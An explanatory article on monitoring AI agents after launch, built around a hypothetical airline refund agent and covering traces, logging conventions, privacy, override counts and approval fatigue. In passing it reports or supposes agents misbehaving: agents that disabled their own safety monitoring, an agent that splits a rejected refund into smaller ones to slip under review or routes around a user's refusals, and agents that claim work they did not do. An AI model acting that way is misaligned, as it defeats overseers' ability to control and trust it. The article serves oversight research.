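# Monitoring AI agents after launch: overrides, near misses, latency and user behaviour as guides to tuning

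## What a deployed agent is and why it is watched after launch

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. The model reads a request, picks a tool such as a database search or a payment system, reads the result and picks again, until it finishes the task or stops without finishing. Companies run agents that write software, process insurance claims and answer customers. The organisation that runs an agent for its users is the operator, whether or not it built the model. In monitoring after launch, or post-deployment monitoring, the operator records and measures what the agent does with real users, and changes the agent when the measurements justify it.

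Operators also test agents before launch, and this testing overlaps a good deal with monitoring. But some faults appear only in use, and many of these raise no error message, so they go unnoticed unless someone is monitoring the agent.

### One refund request

Suppose an airline's service agent handles 10,000 conversations a week and attempts 6,000 booking changes or refunds in them. It has to send the 1,200 larger refunds to staff for approval. The other 4,800 attempts go ahead without anyone checking them first.

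A customer writes that she booked two seats at $180 each, that her sister can no longer travel, and that she wants a refund for her sister's seat. The agent requests the booking from the reservation database, then the fare rules from another system. The rules allow a full refund. Each request to a program outside the model is a tool call, and these first two only read information. The third tells the payment system to send money to the customer's card. This is a state-changing action because it alters something in the world. The agent then sends her a message confirming the refund.

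Her message and everything the agent does up to its reply make up one turn. If she then asks about baggage, that starts another turn, and the whole conversation is a session. The trace is the time-stamped record of everything the agent read, produced and did in the task. Logging software assembles it from the model and its tools.

Now suppose the third call requests $360 instead of $180. The payment system accepts it because the customer originally paid $360, and the amount is too low to need staff approval. The customer receives a confirmation, and the airline loses $180. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the outcome of a task, which is the final state of the systems the agent acted on, from what the agent says in its last message. For example, an agent can say that a flight is booked when the database holds no reservation.

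The same guide treats an agent as a model combined with a harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs and runs its tool calls, so changing either one changes the agent.

### Why testing before launch falls short

An agent can pass a test once and fail the same test the next time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task, with randomness in the models' word choice turned off where the settings allowed it. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails scores 1, as does one that always succeeds, because the formula measures repeatability rather than accuracy. Four successes in five give 0.36. Scores were low for every model, and two years of releases had improved overall reliability much less than accuracy. Many models also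 did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. The customer-service part of the study used only 26 airline tasks, so the exact scores deserve some caution.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) also found that results varied when agents repeated identical tasks, on 18% of tasks with the most consistent model and 46% with the least consistent. Of 24 tasks that an agent passed at least once, it passed only 12 every time. In the same configuration, the least consistent model's results varied on 25% of tasks in the larger set from which those tasks came. If an airline's agent handles a certain kind of request correctly 75% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it serves three such customers in a row correctly is 0.75³, or about 42%.

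Real customers also differ from test customers. Test designers often have a second language model play the customer, which is cheap and repeatable. To check this practice, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, then ran 31 simulators through the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The simulators were polite and gave all their details at once, whereas people wrote short messages, left things out and lost patience. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) adds that simulators are especially poor stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Zhou's participants were also playing a role, so real customers, such as a traveller stranded at a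 gate, may behave differently from them.

Their study also found a problem with the test's definition of success. The test passes a task when the final database matches an expected state. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successes, and 33% of those that passed it to be failures or only partial successes. Known errors in the test explain some of this disagreement, but a high score before launch still partly reflects someone's guess about what customers will count as a good result.

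Conditions also change after the test. Rabanser and colleagues mention database migrations, new data formats and updated tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that an agent's surroundings can change even during a session, as when a flight sells out while the customer is deciding. Operators also change the agent, for example by upgrading its model. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed teams that kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade could break the agent's workflow.

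Anthropic had a bad spring of this kind in 2026 with Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a run of user complaints to three separate changes:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, to cut long waits.
- On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had sat idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent kept losing track of why it was doing what it was doing.
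- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered the quality of the code.

The second change passed human and automated code review and several layers of tests. The third went through weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations, run after users complained, showed a 3% drop. Users noticed the problems first, but Anthropic initially could not easily tell their reports from the usual complaints.

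### What uptime and error counts leave out

People who run ordinary software watch whether the service is up, how fast it responds and how many requests end in an error. These measures matter for agents too, but in the refund example they all looked good. The service was up, all three tool calls succeeded, and the customer got her answer in seconds.

Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) write in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its accuracy, fairness or safety gets worse. Engineers use the term "silent failure" for a wrong result that raises no error and looks normal to the system. Wrong refunds are a realistic example. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check airline conversations against four rules, including identity checks and a ban on unauthorised changes, and found that agents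 most often broke the rule requiring correct charges and refunds. The newest models broke the rules much less often, but incorrect amounts remained the most common violation.

### What is known about current practice

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of the field, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (report AI 800-4). For the survey, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 participants from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 attendees from a NIST consortium. They define monitoring broadly, as any measurement, continuous or not, once a system is in at least partial working use. The definition covers both a manager reading fifty traces every Friday and an automatic alarm. They sort the work into six categories, shown here with examples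 for the airline.

| Category | What it measures | Example for the airline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of refunds with the correct amount |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Response times and failed database calls |
| Human factors | The quality and transparency of people's dealings with the system | Whether customers understand what the agent has changed |
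| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Attempts to talk the agent into refunds that are not due |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Handling of passengers' personal data |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on human flourishing | Whether some groups of passengers regularly get worse treatment |

Everyone at the workshops seems to have agreed that monitoring is necessary, but Rao and colleagues call its best practices, validated methods and even common terms "nascent". One participant said that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the published literature, which the NIST team reads as a possible sign that researchers have neglected them. The survey collected opinions and did not test any monitoring method, and its literature search ended in June 2025.

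Later evidence is not much more reassuring. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources in a paper dated November 2026. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported evaluation only offline or under controlled conditions, and nine reported evaluation in live production. All the material on monitoring how agents execute their tasks came from outside the academic literature, much of it from companies with a product to sell. An operator choosing a tool today therefore relies largely on the vendor's claims.

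Pan and colleagues studied how operators run agents by interviewing 20 teams and surveying 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They focused on the 86 survey responses that described agents in production or pilot use. Reliability was the main difficulty, and teams mostly dealt with it by limiting the agents' autonomy. Sixty-eight percent of the deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied on people to judge the results. Among the interviewed teams, 75% had no formal benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected answers) and used live comparisons between versions, user feedback and production monitoring instead. These teams rely on monitoring after launch for much of what other teams learn from testing.

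Respondents could skip questions, so the 68% comes from 60 answers and the 74% from 31. The 75% is 15 teams out of 20. The paper's abstract describes the 74% as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could tick several methods, and 52% also reported using a language model as a judge. The 74% therefore includes every team that reported using human evaluation, whether or not it was their main method.

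Pan and colleagues found their participants largely through professional networks and events for agent developers, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The findings are also dated, because several teams were building on Claude Sonnet 4 or OpenAI's o3, which newer models have long since overtaken. The ten-step figure has probably dated the most. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their numbers as "fixed prevalence estimates".

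### Rates, denominators and confidence intervals

A rate is a count of events divided by the number of times the event could have happened. The second number is the denominator, and it is easy to choose the wrong one. If the airline's staff reject 60 refunds in a week, that is 5% of the 1,200 refunds they reviewed, 1% of the 6,000 changes the agent attempted and 0.6% of the 10,000 conversations. All three figures are correct, but only the 5% measures how often reviewers disagreed with the agent.

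A measured rate also varies by chance. A 95% confidence interval is a range that allows for this. If someone drew many samples and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. For 60 rejections in 1,200, or 5%, the range is roughly 3.9% to 6.4%. Three rejections in 60 is also 5%, but the range is about 2% to 14%, so a rise to 8% the next week might be due to chance alone.

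The same calculation (by the Wilson formula, a standard choice for small samples) shows how loosely the production study pins down its headline figures.

| Finding by Pan and colleagues | Count | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most ten steps before a person intervenes | about 41 of 60 | 68% | 56% to 79% |
| Human evaluation in use | 23 of 31 | 74% | 57% to 86% |
| No formal benchmark | 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |

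These ranges understate the uncertainty because the formula assumes a random sample, and people who attend agent-developer events are not one. More responses from the same events would narrow the ranges but would not make the sample random.

### Four early signals

Waiting for outright failures is a slow way to discover an agent's mistakes. Pan and colleagues describe an AI insurance agent whose developers learn of its mistakes only through delayed consequences such as financial losses. Overrides, near misses, latency and user behaviour can help an operator find problems sooner.

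A person overrides an agent by rejecting, stopping, editing, reversing or taking over what it proposed or did. If the airline's reviewers keep halving refunds on two-seat bookings, they have found the $360 error among the 1,200 refunds they see, and the airline has good reason to look for it among the 4,800 changes they don't see.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or because something stopped it. For example, the agent might request a $3,600 refund, which the payment system refuses because refunds cannot exceed the price paid. The same fault could have produced a wrong refund within that limit, which would have gone through, so the blocked request reveals a weakness before it costs anyone money.

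Latency is the time the agent takes to reply. If replies that used to take eight seconds start taking twenty, the fare-rules system may be failing and the agent may be calling it repeatedly. The answers can stay correct for some time while this happens.

User behaviour covers how customers respond to the agent, such as rephrasing a request it has misunderstood, asking for a person, giving up halfway, or coming back the next day with the same problem. It can expose faults that every internal test has missed, as it did for Claude Code. It is less likely to reveal mistakes in the customer's favour. The woman with $360 on her card has no reason to write in, and the airline will probably find that error only by comparing its payments with its fare rules.

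## Recording what the agent does

The airline can find the $360 refund only if it recorded, at the time, what the customer asked for, what the fare rules allowed and what the payment system paid out. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, a position paper that reports no new experiment, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue that operators should base their testing and debugging on the trace, because an agent's early mistake may have no visible effect until many steps later, and many failures show up only in the trace.

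### What a useful trace holds

Huo and colleagues list four kinds of information in each step of a trace: the agent's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action it took and the result. Monitoring also needs session and turn identifiers to tie the steps together, start and end times to show where a delay arose, and approvals and overrides to show where a person stepped in. The trace needs the cost, the final outcome, and the versions of the model, the prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the tools and the guards (automatic checks that can block an action before it takes effect).

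The airline's trace for the wrong refund might look like the table below. The versions recorded in it are model 2026-10-12, prompt 41, tools 17, guards 9 and fare rules 2026-12-01.

| Step | Seconds from start | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Agent turn | 0.0–8.0 | Session 58213, turn 1. Customer wants a refund for one of two seats |
| Model call | 0.0–1.6 | Requests the booking |
| Tool call: booking database | 1.6–2.1 | Booking K7Q2, two seats at $180, $360 paid |
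| Model call | 2.1–3.4 | Requests the fare rules |
| Tool call: fare rules | 3.4–3.9 | Rules allow a full refund for each seat |
| Model call | 3.9–5.6 | Proposes a refund of $360 |
| Approval check | 5.6–5.7 | Amount below the limit for staff review, so no person saw it |
| Tool call: payment system | 5.7–6.4 | $360 to the original card. Accepted as payment P-8812 |
| Model call | 6.4–8.0 | Writes the confirmation |

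The booking database returned the right prices, and the error first appears in the model call that began at 3.9 seconds. The airline should therefore examine the model and its prompt rather than the database.

The approval row is needed to count approvals correctly. Anthropic's logs for Cowork, one of its agents, record whether the user approved or rejected each tool action, or the agent went ahead on permissions it already had. If the airline stored only "allowed", its 4,800 unreviewed changes would look like user approvals.

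To track cost, it is better to store counts of tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure text, than dollar amounts. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, recommends keeping the price list outside the trace so that old counts stay valid when prices change. He also warns that OpenAI's input count includes text read from a cache, whereas Anthropic's excludes it. An operator that copies both numbers into one chart will make heavily cached Anthropic calls look almost free.

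### Spans and the OpenTelemetry conventions

Each row of the table is a span, a record of one operation with its start time, its end time and the identifier of the operation that contains it. These identifiers link the spans into a tree, in which the agent turn contains the eight other spans. If the agent handed refunds to a sub-agent (a second agent that does part of the task), the sub-agent would have its own span containing its model and tool calls.

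Software from different makers can share such records only if the names used in them match. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for monitoring data, including conventions for generative AI. Its *Inside the LLM Call* shows a typical tree, in which a span called `invoke_agent` contains a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for the conversation, the agent's version, the model that the operator requested and the model that responded. The two models can differ. In the document's examples, the requested model is "gpt-4" and the responding model is "gpt-4-0613", a particular release.

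OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release there by August 21. On December 4, Holloran found everything in the repository still marked "Development", so names can change, and some already have. Version 1.37, for example, replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to the database company Greptime (2026). After such a change, a chart that looks for the old name keeps running but loses data, perhaps from only some of the servers. A mix of old and new names is likely across servers, because OpenTelemetry tells the makers of older logging tools to keep the old names as the default until the operator opts in to the new ones.

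Even so, the conventions are worth using now. Several programming agents already export records in OpenTelemetry's format, and Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026) reports that Anthropic added trace export for agents on its platform, in public beta, in October 2026. The operator can limit the problems renaming causes by staying on one version of the conventions and converting names in one place. *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026), from Honeycomb, which sells storage for such records, puts the conversion in the collector, a program that receives the records before they are stored.

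### Joining later outcomes to the trace

When the turn ends after eight seconds, the trace shows only that the payment system accepted P-8812. Evidence that the refund was wrong may arrive days later from an accountant, the customer or her bank, and someone has to attach it to the right trace.

Shared identifiers make this possible. When the agent's software requests the refund, it writes the trace identifier into the payment record and the payment number into the trace. Suppose an accountant reverses $180 of payment P-8812 nine days later. A nightly program reads the reversal, uses the payment number to find the trace, and adds the reversal's date, amount and source to a table of outcomes. It doesn't change the original trace, because an investigator may need to know what information the airline had at the time.

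Complaints are harder to match to a conversation. A passenger who writes in will probably quote a booking reference, but several conversations may have involved that booking. The airline can link the complaint to the latest conversation that changed the booking, but it should mark that link as a guess in the outcome table.

Late outcomes also make recent weeks look better than they are. If 24 of each week's 4,800 unreviewed changes eventually lead to a complaint, but only ten of those complaints arrive within seven days, the newest week shows a rate of 0.2% against 0.5% for older weeks, even though the agent has not improved. A fair comparison counts complaints over the same period after each change, such as 30 days.

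Many traces never get an outcome. Rao and colleagues quote research that describes the correct answers needed to check a deployed system as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". The airline should therefore count a refund that nobody complains about as unknown. If it counts such refunds as correct, it will record the woman's extra $180 as a success.

### What to keep and for how long

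Storage costs need not stop the airline from keeping every trace for a while. Huo and colleagues note that a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, which is about 400 kilobytes at four characters a token. Even if all 10,000 weekly conversations were that long, a week's text would take up only about 4 gigabytes. This assumes that the airline stores each message once. OpenTelemetry's field for input messages holds the whole chat history sent to the model, so filling it in on every model call stores the same text many times.

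An operator with far more traffic, or one whose vendor charges by volume, may have to keep only a sample of traces. If the software chooses which to keep as each trace starts, it has little information to use. OpenTelemetry recommends making the operation, provider, model and server address available at that point, but none of these shows whether a refund will be correct. If the software waits until the end, it can keep every trace with an error, an override or a state-changing action, and a random tenth of the rest. Most silent failures outside those groups will still be lost. With a random tenth of all traces, the airline would have a trace for only about one complaint in ten. Keeping a trace doesn't ensure that anyone reads it, so the operator must separately choose which ones to review.

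The airline can also choose between keeping the full text and keeping only derived labels, such as "customer asked for a person" or "refund for one seat of several". Labels are smaller, easier to count and less sensitive. But if the airline discovers a new kind of error in March and has kept only labels from January, it cannot search January's records for that error.

By default, OpenTelemetry doesn't record prompts or tool arguments, because both can contain sensitive data. The airline's trace would then show that a payment call took 0.7 seconds and succeeded, but not the $360. I think this default is reasonable for conversation text but wrong for any tool that moves money.

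 The airline can record the amount, the currency and the booking reference as separate fields and store the messages elsewhere, under tighter control.

The period of storage should depend on how late the evidence arrives. If card disputes can reach the airline after three months, a 30-day limit destroys the traces that would explain them. One workable plan for the airline, with invented periods, is this:

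| Record | How long | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation text | 120 days, longer for open disputes | A small review team, which logs a reason each time |
| Amounts, times, versions, approvals and outcomes | 18 months | Engineers and analysts |
| Weekly totals without personal data | No limit | Anyone at the airline |

Who can see the recorded data matters as much as how long it is kept. Holloran points out that a company's tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than the company's own database, so an engineer who turns on content recording can expose passenger details to more people. Anthropic lets business customers send the traces from its Microsoft Office add-ins to their own collector, so they control retention and encryption.

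### Privacy

The customer may explain that her sister is too ill to travel. The trace then contains health information about someone who never used the agent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which applies to many airlines, requires a stated purpose for keeping personal data and forbids keeping more than that purpose needs, or keeping it for longer. It sets no general retention period, and its rules for health data are stricter. Passengers can also request a copy of their data and, in many cases, its deletion, so the airline must be able to find every trace about a given person.

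The law can also limit who can help with an investigation. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent it from sharing logs.

Software can remove names and card numbers before storage, but this does not make a trace anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a study of chatbot conversations in which detectors of personal information missed most of the sensitive material. They also cite a warning in another paper that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could identify a user even when the identifier reveals nothing. For example, anyone with access to the booking system could probably work out who cancelled one of two seats on a particular flight at 14:02.

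Aggregate analysis avoids some of this exposure. In Anthropic's tool Clio, a model summarises each conversation without identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions of groups above a minimum size. Privacy-preserving analysis can cover a lot of use, as when Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Clio's developers acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail. If the airline's analysts could see only groups of at least 50 conversations, they might never see a fault that caused 40 wrong refunds a week. They also couldn't open the one trace that explains a complaint. The airline could use aggregates to learn what customers use the agent for, but it would still need individual records for its payments.

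### What the provider, the operator and the user can see

| | Model provider | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Whatever the operator sends to the model | All of it, if the operator records it | Own messages and the replies |
| Tool calls | The model's requests and the results sent back to it | Requests, results and the tools' own records | Usually only the agent's description |
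| Links between steps | Often missing across separate requests | Available if the identifiers survive | Own conversation only |
| Later outcomes | Rarely any | Reversals, complaints and card disputes | Card statement, or trouble at the gate |

What the provider can see varies by product. For a usage study in February 2026, Anthropic could link requests across sessions in Claude Code, its own product, but it analysed other companies' agents one tool call at a time and could not reconstruct how the calls were related. A provider in that position might see a request to refund $360 without being able to tell that the customer wanted $180. It may also have agreed to keep little of the data that passes through its systems.

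The operator has the fullest view, but only of software it controls. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that they could not see what outside applications did with their data. They were also concerned about employees using AI services on personal accounts, which may leave the employer with no record. The user sees the least of the system, but only she knows for certain that she wanted one seat refunded.

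### How records mislead

Version stamps are easy to omit and hard to reconstruct later. Suppose the share of refunds that staff reject rises from 5% to 8% in a week when the airline changed both the prompt and a guard. The airline can't separate the effects of the two changes by date alone, especially if some customers still got the old version. OpenTelemetry's version field is free text supplied by the application, so it helps only if the airline updates it after every change, including those to prompts and guards. The stamp also has to cover reference data such as fare rules, or an investigator will judge an old refund by the new rules.

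When one agent calls another without passing on the trace identifier, the sub-agent starts a new trace, and its refund has no visible connection to the customer's request. Matching traces by time works poorly because ten thousand conversations a week is about one a minute, so several will often be in progress at once. Rao and colleagues also cite research on large distributed systems which finds that communication delays make it impossible to capture every agent's state at the same instant.

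A trace can also be complete and still be wrong. Suppose the payment system pays $180, but its reply gets lost. The trace records an error, the agent tries again, and the payment system pays another $180. The trace now shows one failed refund and one successful refund, but the customer has received $360. An operator that logs only the agent's messages is even worse off, because it has only the agent's account of its own work. The airline should check the refund amount in the trace against the payment system's records every night. Giving both attempts the same request number would let the payment system detect the second as a duplicate and reject it.

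An agent that can run commands or edit files may be able to change or delete its own logs. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI disclosed two cases in October 2026 in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. The software around the agent should therefore write the trace and immediately send it to storage that the agent has no permission to change. A separate program can then raise an alarm when a payment has no matching trace.

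## Counting overrides, approvals and interruptions

With approvals and overrides recorded in its traces, the airline can count how often people disagree with its agent. But the count depends on the people as well as the agent, because careless reviewers rarely disagree.

### Kinds of override and their denominators

People can override the agent at different moments, and each kind of override needs its own denominator.

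| Override | Example | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | A reviewer refuses an $1,800 refund | Refunds sent for review (1,200 a week) |
| Edit | A reviewer cuts the $1,800 to $900 and approves it | Refunds sent for review (1,200 a week) |
| Interruption | A customer stops the agent while it is still working | Turns |
| Reversal | An accountant takes back $180 nine days later | Changes that went through, each followed for the same period |
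| Takeover | A member of staff finishes the conversation | Conversations (10,000 a week) |

A single "override rate" would mix these denominators, and it would also change whenever the airline changed the buttons on its reviewers' screens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes two human checks in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a plain confirmation and a "return of control" that lets a person change the details before the action runs. If the airline's reviewers can only approve or reject, a reviewer who wants to pay $900 instead of $1,800 has to reject the refund. Once the airline adds an edit button, rejections will fall even though the agent is the same.

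Convenience also affects how often people take over from an agent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 programming sessions for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer wanted. Usually the developer objected and the agent corrected the problem. The developer took over in only 5.5% of episodes, but in 13.3% of those where the agent had done more than the developer asked. This is probably because clicking "undo" is easier than explaining to an agent what to remove.

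Many people let the agent finish and then object. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. Developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. After 45.7% of turns, once the agent had finished, they corrected it, rejected the result or reported a failure. An operator that counted only interruptions would miss about nine-tenths of these objections. Some disagreement never reached the agent. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into the developers' saved work, mostly because developers left the rest out.

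Counting objections in conversation requires written rules. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) has a model grader, a language model that judges traces, apply three labels. A person has "corrected" the agent if they say it got something wrong and want that fixed, "interrupted" it if they stopped it before it finished, and "redirected" it if its behaviour made them change the approach or the task. A question that casts doubt on the agent's choice counts as a correction, so a customer who writes "Why $360?" has corrected the airline's agent. Answering the agent's question or adding information it could not have had doesn't count.

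The airline should also link each rejection to what the agent does next. A programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) refused several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The programmer could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. At the airline, a reviewer might reject an $1,800 refund, and the agent might then issue six refunds of $300, each too small to need review. The log would show a successful rejection even though the customer had received the full $1,800.

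### Interruptions and automatic approval in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the largest published set of override counts. The study could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, which at the time asked permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions.

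Experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic plausibly suggests that new users check each step in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Someone who saw only one of these measures could wrongly conclude that experienced users had stopped supervising or that the agent was getting worse. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and the default settings push newcomers towards approving each step. The automatic-approval figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have differed from the rest from the start.

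Anthropic also had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The right-hand column below is an interpretation added here.

| Why people interrupted | Share | Does it point to a fault in the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Often, though the user may have left something out |
| The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Usually |
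| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | No |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | No |
| They changed the requirements | 5% | No |

These are only the common reasons, and they add up to 68%. At least 19% of the interruptions had nothing to do with a mistake, so treating every interruption as a failure would overstate the agent's faults.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which makes it more likely that the fall reflects real improvement and not just that employees had stopped checking. Claude judged both the difficulty and the success, so this is weaker evidence than, for example, a count of programs that passed an outside test.

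The study is also limited to one company's models over a few months, and its strongest findings concern software work, where people can test a result before relying on it. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying conversations to check Claude's labels. Where they could check against internal data, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person who wasn't there. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. Among tasks that other companies gave its models, it estimated that a person was involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones.

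Baumann and colleagues provide a partial outside check on Anthropic's figures. In the Claude Code sessions they studied, people interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, which is close to Anthropic's figure for new users. But the agent asked questions in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted it, whereas Anthropic found the reverse. The developers had chosen to publish their sessions and are probably not typical users, so this difference remains unresolved.

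Percentages from developer surveys aren't directly comparable with percentages from interruption logs. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in. Sixty-five percent chose "misunderstood the task" or a wrong direction, 54% a wrong or overcomplicated approach, 51% changes beyond the request and 34% a risky or destructive command. These are shares of developers, whereas Anthropic's 32% is a share of interruptions. A problem that almost every developer meets once a year could score very high in the survey but account for almost none of the logged interruptions.

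Much supervision produces no override to count. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and identifies four forms of oversight: setting limits before the work starts, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. The developers rarely watched. They preferred to split a job into small pieces, agree a plan and check the output, and much of this prevents errors that would otherwise lead to overrides. One developer, finding that an agent seldom recovered after a correction, would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. In a log, this would look like an interruption followed by an unrelated task. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, so people who run agents for hours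 may supervise them differently.

### What a rejection rate can mean

Suppose the airline's reviewers reject 36 of the week's 1,200 refunds, a rate of 3.0% (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 4.1%). The agent may be good, or the reviewers may be approving whatever they see. If the rate were 15%, the agent might be bad, or the reviewers might be unusually attentive or fussy.

Comparing reviewers can help separate these explanations. If the airline assigns refunds at random and one reviewer rejects 1% while another rejects 8%, most of the difference comes from the reviewers. Differences between people can be large. When Wu and colleagues asked how much independence developers gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while the kind of work explained only 2.1%. The airline's rejection rate could therefore change just because different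 reviewers are on shift.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading.

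These figures don't show whether that is right. Most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so even an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to refine it, and a plan is easier to read than a command. The 97% also excludes actions that users had already exempted from review. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Finding out whether people read the prompts requires showing them a prompt for a command they should reject.

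### The tester experiment

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test was about. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It recorded the tester's answer but never ran the command.

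The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automatic check, in which a second model reviews each action before it runs, and the check blocked 937, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's block rate stayed flat.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making it the default. The setting was also artificial: the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. Knowing they were being evaluated could also have made them more careful. The artificial setting less easily explains the fall from 17% to 5%, because it was present throughout the session. But the comparison would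 be weaker if people with long sessions were careless from the beginning.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a note on *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but objected that the check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands (116 of 1,053). The testers refused only six of those 116, so adding a tired reviewer after the check would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The check may also fail more often outside the experiment. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also warned in that post against replacing careful human review of high-stakes systems with the check.

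Anthropic also re-examined sessions from real work that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. The comparison is suggestive, but users mostly chose their own mode and the sample includes only flagged sessions, so it can't show what would happen if the same person switched modes.

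### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention from answering many prompts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 people answered questions about permissions; 33.6% of them said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. People probably underreport such habits. Salerno and colleagues warn that a run of approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so it is poor evidence of what the user wants and a doubtful basis for training an agent.

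In a survey of developers by Wu and colleagues, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Knowing the dangers didn't seem to help either. Seventy percent of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents.

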